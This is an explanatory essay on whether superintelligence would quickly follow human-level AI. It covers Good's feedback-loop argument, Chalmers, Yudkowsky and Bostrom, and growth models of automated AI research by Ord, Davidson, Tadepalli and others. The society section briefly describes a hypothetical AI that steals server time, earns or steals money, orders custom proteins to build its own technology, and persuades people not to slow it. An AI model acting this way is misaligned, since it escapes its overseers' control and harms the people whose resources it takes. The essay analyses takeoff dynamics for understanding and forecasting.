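# Would superintelligence soon follow human-level AI? The unknown facts that decide it

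## The question and the facts it turns on

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the intellectual work that skilled people do, at comparable cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The transition from the first to the second is called takeoff, and takeoff speed refers to how long it takes. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have disagreed about whether superintelligence would follow human-level AI within months, over decades, or not at all. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

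Much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop. People improve AI through research, which is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at it could help build its own successor. If the loop ran fast enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A takeoff does not require an intelligence explosion, because human researchers might also reach superintelligence by improving human-level AI at their ordinary pace for forty years.

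AI systems reach human level at different times on different tasks, so no single date will mark the start of a takeoff. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave chess and mental arithmetic as early examples of superhuman skill, at a time when computers fell far short of people at most other things. In October 2026, the strongest AI systems outdo most experts in some fields, including mathematics, but remain unreliable in others, especially on long projects where nobody has defined success in advance. They also do much of AI research, including a large part of the programming, while people still choose the research priorities and step in when the systems go wrong. Part of the feedback loop is therefore already running, before anyone has human-level AI in the full sense.

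Writers who say that superintelligence would come "soon" after human-level AI can mean periods that differ by a factor of thousands. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess. The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote of a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. The length matters because it determines which responses are feasible, such as legislation, which could be passed in eight years but not in an afternoon.

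### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, wrote the classic account of the feedback loop. He had sketched it earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. He gave the fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965):

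1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Each better machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good went straight from the third step to an "intelligence explosion", which he thought would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers and others supplied the fourth step. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, though Vinge kept it. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason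 to doubt his sense of timing but doesn't affect the logic of the four steps.

The logic of Good's argument also has gaps. His machine is superintelligent from the outset, so the argument, taken strictly, concerns what happens after a takeoff and gives no reason to expect one from human-level AI. He compared the machine with any single human, but AI is developed by thousands of people who share tools and results, and a machine that beats each of them separately might add only modestly to what they do together. He assumed that the improvements would not shrink from one machine to the next, that there was room for them above the human level, and that designing a better machine took far more work than building and testing it. He also assumed that the machine or its owners would want a successor and that nobody would prevent it. Finally, he didn't say how long each step would take. All four steps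 of his argument could be valid even if a century passed between machines, which would be too slow to call an explosion.

### How later writers reopened the question

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. His argument goes from AI as intelligent as an average human, to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, to superintelligence, which he defined as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The step from the first stage to the second needs what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible. Copying a brain in software might not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, which companies use to build AI today, probably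 is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The second move depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 49 generations the last system is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is that the gains halve, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Capability then never rises more than about 21% above the start. Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't determine how soon superintelligence would arrive. Forty-nine generations take less than a year if each takes a week, and about half a century if each takes a year. To conclude that it would arrive soon, Chalmers also assumed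 that such systems would run on hardware much faster than brains.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Turing, who helped invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing comparable. This is weak evidence for a law about machines, since it shows what one gifted person did with the mathematics of his day and reveals little about whether a tenth or fortieth round of improvement would go as well. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the idea depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the grounds for doubt.

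Chalmers also conceded that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one scale, it will fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore admitted only scales that agree well enough with the intuitive idea of intelligence. Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured, so he restated the argument in terms of particular abilities. This version requires one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about must rise along with it.

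In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of MIRI recast the thesis as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it puts its thinking into better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, and whether it can keep doing so. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If all of them had arrived at once, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky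 warned that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The example does separate how much each round gives back from how long a round takes (its generation time), which people easily confuse.

He then described what different returns would look like:

- With k below 1 there is a fizzle. Most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
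- With k just above 1 there is a combustion. AI gradually takes over the world's intellectual work and growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- With k well above 1, and short rounds, there is an explosion. People have never been able to spend the proceeds of their discoveries on larger or faster brains, and an AI could do the equivalent.

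Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he treated the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem and asked each side to state a curve for those returns that past evidence could refute.

Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to improvement). Doubling the effort doubles the rate if resistance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if resistance also doubles. As *Superintelligence 6* notes, the equation is true by definition, so the useful question is how effort and resistance change. Bostrom expected effort to rise, first because success would attract money and then because the AI would do more of the work itself. He expected resistance to hold steady or fall, for instance because a new AI could read the whole internet or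 run on far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he could not exclude a slow one.

The guide questions whether a system's own work would noticeably speed up its improvement before what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which that work drives most of the improvement. For example, if Google made its search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would be too small to notice. One reader's comment under the guide adds that builders would probably have used the internet and cheap hardware before reaching human level, so neither would then provide a sudden boost. Developments since support this, at least for text, as companies now train their systems on a large part of the public web well before those systems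 match skilled people.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* mainly objects that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is. In response to a similar objection, MIRI said that Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations and that nothing depends on intelligence being a single number. The reply is fair, but a ratio whose terms nobody can measure can only help sort claims. It can't produce a forecast without facts about what a better mind can do, how research progresses, and how the world reacts.

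### Unknowns about intelligence

There may be much room for improvement above the best humans. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. Computers also have faster hardware, and MIRI quotes Bostrom as saying that transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire. But speed is not the same as better judgement, and the room for improvement differs from task to task. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence cannot beat a human who plays perfectly. Nobody knows whether running an economy, persuading a voter or designing an AI is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess, where computers kept improving long after they had beaten the world champion.

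One unknown is whether a smarter mind could do more than many copies of a human-level one. Bostrom distinguished a superintelligence that thinks faster, one made up of many cooperating minds, and one that thinks better. The first two could follow human-level AI almost at once, because people can copy software and run it on more chips. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, illustrates how the first two differ. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If superintelligence requires better thinking, a million copies of a competent researcher may not amount to it, and it would come only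 after better designs are found.

Chalmers called it a substantive open question whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. An AI could become very good at programming and stay mediocre at diplomacy or medicine. But he suspected that enough abilities would improve together, partly because an AI that was superb at designing AI systems but had no talent for medicine might still design a system that had it.

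### Unknowns about new knowledge

A discovery can make the next one easier or harder to find. Computers help engineers design better computers, and new scientific instruments let researchers study questions they couldn't study before. But researchers also take the easy problems first, which leaves the harder ones for later. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments, which won a Nobel prize, were fairly simple once somebody had thought of them. The physicist said that a few years later, a publishable result required a stack of flawless layers with wires in exact positions, which was extremely hard to make but had become close to normal for the field. If AI research gets harder in this way, a growing number of AI researchers may only keep progress at its old pace. Whether progress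 speeds up depends on how quickly research effort grows compared with the difficulty of the problems.

Research can require equipment as well as thinking. MIRI calculated that scientists working a million times as fast as humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, but noted that if a breakthrough depends on a new particle accelerator, somebody has to build it first. The closest equivalent in AI research is compute, or computing power, which has three main uses. Training compute builds the final model. Experimental compute tests ideas, usually on smaller models, before developers train the final one. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or do research.

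Suppose a company has 100 chips. It uses 40 to train its next model, 40 to test ideas, and 20 to run copies of its current model that work as AI researchers. Reaching a certain level of ability used to take the 40 training chips 100 days, but the copies find a method that takes 50. The company's algorithmic efficiency has doubled, because it needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. Without buying more chips, it can stop training after 50 days or train for the full 100 and get a better model. To find further methods faster, it might move 20 chips from testing ideas to running copies. It would then have twice as many AI researchers but half as much computing power for their experiments. Whether this would help depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, and researchers disagree sharply about that.

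### Unknowns about society

An AI only slightly better than humans might be able to gain resources quickly. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI buys or steals time on other people's servers, which lets it grow without waiting for new chip factories. By the time it has used up these easy gains, it is clever enough to order custom proteins from laboratories by email and build its own technology from them. Whether these steps would work depends partly on the AI, but also on how well firms guard their servers, whether laboratories check their orders, and how quickly an intruder can put stolen chips to use. If defences are weak, the AI could become rich within a week, but strong defences could leave the same AI stuck.

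Chalmers thought that a lack of will was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might lose interest in building more capable AI or forbid it, or the systems themselves might not want successors. Vinge, by contrast, held that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first, because every advance in automation brings such a large military and commercial advantage. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not stop the work, for much the same reason. Their answer shows what one audience expected around 2010, when the technology was remote, but it is weaker evidence of what governments would do when faced with a dangerous system.

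### How the answers combine

A yes to one question can matter little if the answer to another is no. If AI could go far beyond the human level but each discovery makes the next much harder, it improves slowly. If good ideas come easily but testing each one occupies a building full of chips for three months, the tests limit the pace of progress. An AI that could outthink any government gains little from that ability while its owners control the electricity and are willing to switch it off.

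Some obstacles would stop a takeoff, and others would only delay it. A ceiling just above the best humans would stop it. So would returns that kept halving, as in Chalmers's series, unless people kept adding researchers or chips from outside. A chip shortage would only delay it, since factories can make more in a few years. A law may do either, depending on whether every country able to do the work obeys it. Repeated short delays can add up to more than one long delay. In the example of 49 generations, a rule requiring one month of safety testing for each new system would add just over four years, compared with two for a single two-year pause.

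The answers also affect one another. An AI that can earn or steal money can buy chips, easing a shortage that would otherwise hold back its research. An unusually persuasive AI makes people less likely to vote to slow it down. It is therefore risky to estimate the chance of a fast takeoff by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. A sceptic might list five conditions, give each an 80% chance, treat them as independent and arrive at 33% for all five. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all five hold is higher than that. And a fast takeoff doesn't need all five if cheap copies of an AI can make up for the lack of a smarter one.

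## Growth models: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists usually model the feedback loop with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, to describe how technology improves across a whole economy. Applied to AI, it relates the pace of progress to the number of researchers and to how far the technology has already come:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

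A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about half if λ is 0.6, because some of the extra people try the same ideas or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that growth rate by about 29% unless more researchers join.

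A team of fixed size therefore improves efficiency by a smaller percentage each year. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, and each doubling of research labour then supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. The definition uses cumulative effort because today's technology builds on all past work.

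### Replacing human researchers with AI

In Jones's equation, better technology does not by itself produce more researchers. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that closes the loop. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

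rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose the company buys no more chips, so C stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, they all take the same time.

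Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both his exponent and the return to research exceed 1 only when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the return to research is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. From here on, r means λ/β.

Ord also points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But if many copies of a competent researcher cannot replace a better one, the equation may overstate what the extra copies achieve.

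To see what the threshold means in practice, suppose that the first doubling after automation takes six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. The time they take depends on λ and β:

| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
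| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 11.2 months | 84 months |

An r above 1 is not enough to make superintelligence arrive soon. If r is 1.2, progress keeps accelerating, but the thousandfold gain still takes almost four years, only 15 months less than at a constant pace. The same gain takes seven years if r is 0.83, with progress slowing throughout.

The initial jump in speed matters at least as much as whether r is above 1, and may matter more. When AI takes over research, the workforce may grow within weeks from a few thousand people to the equivalent of many more, which would speed up progress before the feedback loop had completed one cycle. If progress became eight times as fast, every time in the last column would shrink to an eighth. The slowing run, with r at 0.83, would then finish in under 11 months, compared with 28 months for the fastest run without a jump.

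The example also assumes that research requires only thinking. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include experimental compute and hold it fixed. They assume that a 1% increase in thinking raises total research input by only about 0.5%, with experimental compute accounting for the other half. This halves the effect of λ, so in the run where r was 2, r falls to exactly 1 and the ten doublings take 60 months instead of 28. Their formula still lets extra thinking partly make up for scarce experiments. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, progress will stall sooner.

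### Growth to infinity and the length of each round

If r is above 1, the equation makes efficiency infinite after a finite time. In the run with r at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 32 months. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote at that point. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and some papers use "intelligence explosion" only in this sense. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could fit well for a while and then fail as growth meets some limit. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any fixed date.

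One way to get such growth is to change the form of the equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn from their colleagues. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), and its number of digits doubles at regular intervals. From 100, it might go to 10,000 after one interval and 100,000,000 after two. A's percentage growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed rate, but A is finite on every date. This requires a fairly exact balance, and Ord says this case would be little more than a footnote if it were the only one.

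His main argument is about generation time, the length of one round of the loop. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain fed back into research at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Each generation adds a finite amount, however large, so a finite number of generations can't add up to infinity. A singularity would therefore require infinitely many generations in a finite time.

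In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how this could happen. If computers do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. But shrinking times don't guarantee a singularity. If successive generations take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and a singularity never occurs. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gains grow without limit. The gains can even get smaller each time, as long as they shrink slowly enough.

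Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens generation times, become exponential at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off when it meets some other limit.

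A minimum generation time need not delay superintelligence by much. In the run with r at 2, if each generation brings one doubling and takes at least three months, the first four doublings happen as before and the other six take three months each. The thousandfold gain then arrives after 36 months instead of 28. The singularity disappears, but little changes for anyone preparing for the result. Ord points to a related danger. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would still face a decade of progress every year.

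His results also imply that measuring current growth can't settle whether a singularity will happen. If some measure of AI rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth is faster than exponential, but it may continue that way forever without a singularity. A singularity depends on how the loop behaves over its whole future, and strong growth later can make up for weak growth now. Ord still counts measured feedback above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times.

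### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve AI by several routes, and their generation times differ greatly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is the training of a new model, which takes about three months, and some improvements need no new training run.
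- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. Factories then have to adopt the designs and produce enough of the new chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, mine the materials and run the plants. A new factory takes years to build.

They expect AI to automate the loops in this order. AI companies can record their own software work and use the records as training data, but much knowledge of chipmaking passes from one specialist to another and has to be tested in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI.

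In the companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the chance that each loop would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The argument for chip production is the simplest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if the robots also improve their own designs at all, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could work against this, though better technology has so far more than made up for shortages.

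These percentages are the authors' judgements in what they call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and every other human obstacle. Their order is still informative, because the slower loops are judged more likely to accelerate. The most likely one takes years to complete a cycle, while the software loop, which is the fastest, might fade. If it does, that would rule out the most sudden kind of takeoff, but a slower one driven by chips and factories would still be possible.

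The loops can also support each other. According to the note, the returns of loops that run together can be added. If software had a return of 0.7 and chip technology one of 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but their combined return of 1.3 would be enough to accelerate. The note estimates the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. It also cautions that the returns tend to be high or low together. For instance, if more intelligence turns out to help research little, all three loops will be weaker. This makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than if the loops were independent.

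Human population growth is a precedent for a feedback loop that accelerated for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people meant more farmers and more inventors of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson and colleagues expect that acceleration in AI would likewise be one part of an S-shaped curve.

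### Adding up every path of feedback

AI can affect its own progress along more paths than a single equation can easily hold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents these paths as a network. Each point is a quantity, such as efficiency or capability, and each arrow is the influence of one quantity on another. An arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, the system has self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

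Their baseline network has two loops. In one, the current level of efficiency directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency has these effects:

1. It directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%.
2. It also raises AI capability by 0.8%.
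3. Each 1% of added capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.75%.

The core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. These numbers reproduce the run with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. If the 0.8 fell to 0.6, perhaps because good training data had run short, the sum would be 0.95 and progress would begin to fade, even if the other arrows stayed as strong as before.

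With this approach, researchers can try to measure the effects without first settling what intelligence is, but almost nobody has measured the effect of capability on research effort. From a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold but getting stronger.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached a similar condition. Burtsev's reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how quickly research gets harder. If it is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, much as neutrons multiply when Yudkowsky's k is above 1. The agreement is little evidence about AI itself, because both papers start by weighing feedback against rising difficulty. Burtsev adds that, in his simplest model, a company that spends more on research makes faster progress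 without changing the reproduction number. AI could therefore improve rapidly while its feedback was too weak to sustain itself, or the feedback could become self-sustaining before anyone noticed a change of pace.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains from feedback can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain grows by at most 50% every six months, however much the company spends. Companies can also be self-amplifying as a group even if none is on its own. If two companies each have an internal feedback strength of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's published results and former staff, their joint reproduction number is 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would wrongly conclude that the feedback was fading.

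### Spurts and narrow acceleration

Elasticities change as AI improves, so a loop that accelerates today may stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, because AI will help more with some parts of AI development than with others. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 1,000 times as efficient, it will need just 0.05 units, but the total will fall only from 100 units to 50.05, so overall efficiency will roughly double. Further progress will then depend on the other process, which AI can't improve.

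A spurt can also end because one part has little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the chip's output. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and might do so again. Observers could easily mistake quick gains in the easy parts for the start of a lasting acceleration.

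Better algorithms may also be useless without more training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which, for a given amount of computing power, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then automate all its research, make a single leap in capability and have to wait for new chips. Past algorithms did bring larger gains on larger training runs, but this might be because companies were buying more chips and looked for methods that suited larger runs. With a fixed stock, researchers might look for different methods.

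Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Efficiency can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into improving algorithms. Computers can check within minutes whether a program runs faster or a mathematical proof is valid, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. A company strategy or a medical treatment takes longer to check.

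The distinction sharpens Chalmers's question of whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. If equal gains in algorithms add less and less broad capability, the loop can keep speeding up without leading to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but that a narrow one could become broad. For example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might find a way to learn new skills from very few examples, and quickly become good at other things.

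Revenue can also create a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which its owner can spend on chips and data to make the next system more capable. The chips then no longer count as an outside input, because revenue from the loop pays for them. This is already happening at individual AI companies, and in principle it could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but they have not yet estimated their strength.

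### Research tasks that stay with humans

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which only humans can do. He then distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

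Making AI more efficient raises research output only up to a limit, and to go beyond it, AI has to take over more tasks. Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost, so all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the limit is ten times the output of the humans alone. The limit is higher if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, it is about 370 times the output of the humans alone.

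Improving capability alone also fails to keep the feedback loop speeding up, because the supply of chips limits the AI workforce. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000, it has at most 2,000 researchers' worth of labour. Teaching the AI more tasks spreads the same chips over more work. Without gains in efficiency, the AI workforce never grows, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

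Each kind of progress has to pass its own threshold, and the slower one determines what happens in the long run. In Tadepalli's model, progress can still accelerate when humans always keep some tasks, provided the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. A research task that AI cannot do therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, and it would be more useful to know how quickly such tasks are disappearing.

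Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the share depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency was the slower kind of progress in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%, so researchers would learn most by measuring that rate.

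The ranking depends on two of Tadepalli's choices. Tadepalli leaves out training and experimental compute, so a shortage of either could prevent an acceleration that the model allows. Tadepalli also estimates capability indirectly, from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The estimate assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But a short task may require judgement that AI lacks, in which case AI is taking over research more slowly than the estimate implies.

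### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI had taken over all the research at one company. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the amount of thinking rises 900-fold. The company's computing power stays fixed, and no human review or safety pause holds up the work. They drew four inputs at random from these ranges and calculated the results many times over:

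- The initial speed-up of software progress lies between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, r, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It falls steadily towards zero as software nears its ceiling.
- The distance to that ceiling equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.
- Doubling the number of researchers who work at the same time raises the pace by 11% to 52%, with a median of 23%.

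A 900-fold increase in thinking gives a much smaller speed-up, because experiments remain scarce and researchers duplicate one another's work. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Faster thinking helps more because it does not lead to duplication. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups from about 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

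Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They put the chance of fitting three years into four months at about 40%. A "year of progress" here is a year's progress at recent rates, from software and computing power together. They attribute half of that progress to each, so with computing power fixed, three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress. Three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, but in this scenario progress would start from AI that already matched top experts in AI research.

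Much of the 60% comes from the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress becomes more than six times as fast and stays at that pace, six years of progress at the old pace fit into one year without further acceleration. About 60% of the draws from Davidson and Houlden's chosen range start above sixfold. At their median values, acceleration is also slight at first, as each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and progress begins to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

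Acceleration matters more for the extreme results. If the pace stayed constant, only about 21% of the draws would fit three years of progress into four months, roughly half the share in the simulation. To fit ten years of progress into one year, the pace would have to start above twentyfold and the ceiling would have to be far enough away. About 10% of the draws meet both conditions, compared with 18% in the simulation.

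The results therefore depend heavily on a number for which the best evidence is a few surveys and rough calculations about a situation nobody has seen. Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact percentages. They are more confident of the general picture, in which AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as today and might be ten times as fast. Thirty times as fast would need a fundamentally new way of building AI. Two variants of the model, one with time for retraining and one with gradual automation, gave similar results.

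Inputs from the cautious end of the ranges give a quite different result. If the initial speed-up is only twofold and r is below 1, the first year brings less than one year's worth of AI progress, because software has to make up for computing power that no longer grows. Both cases use the same equations, and only measurement can show which inputs are closer to the truth.

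## Theoretical limits: how far above humans an AI could go, and what that would buy

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* ends when software reaches a ceiling. Some ceiling must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. How far above the human level that ceiling lies is a separate question from how much the extra intelligence would help. Even an AI much more intelligent than any person could gain little from it on some tasks, such as guessing coin tosses, where it would do no better than a child.

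### How much better software could get

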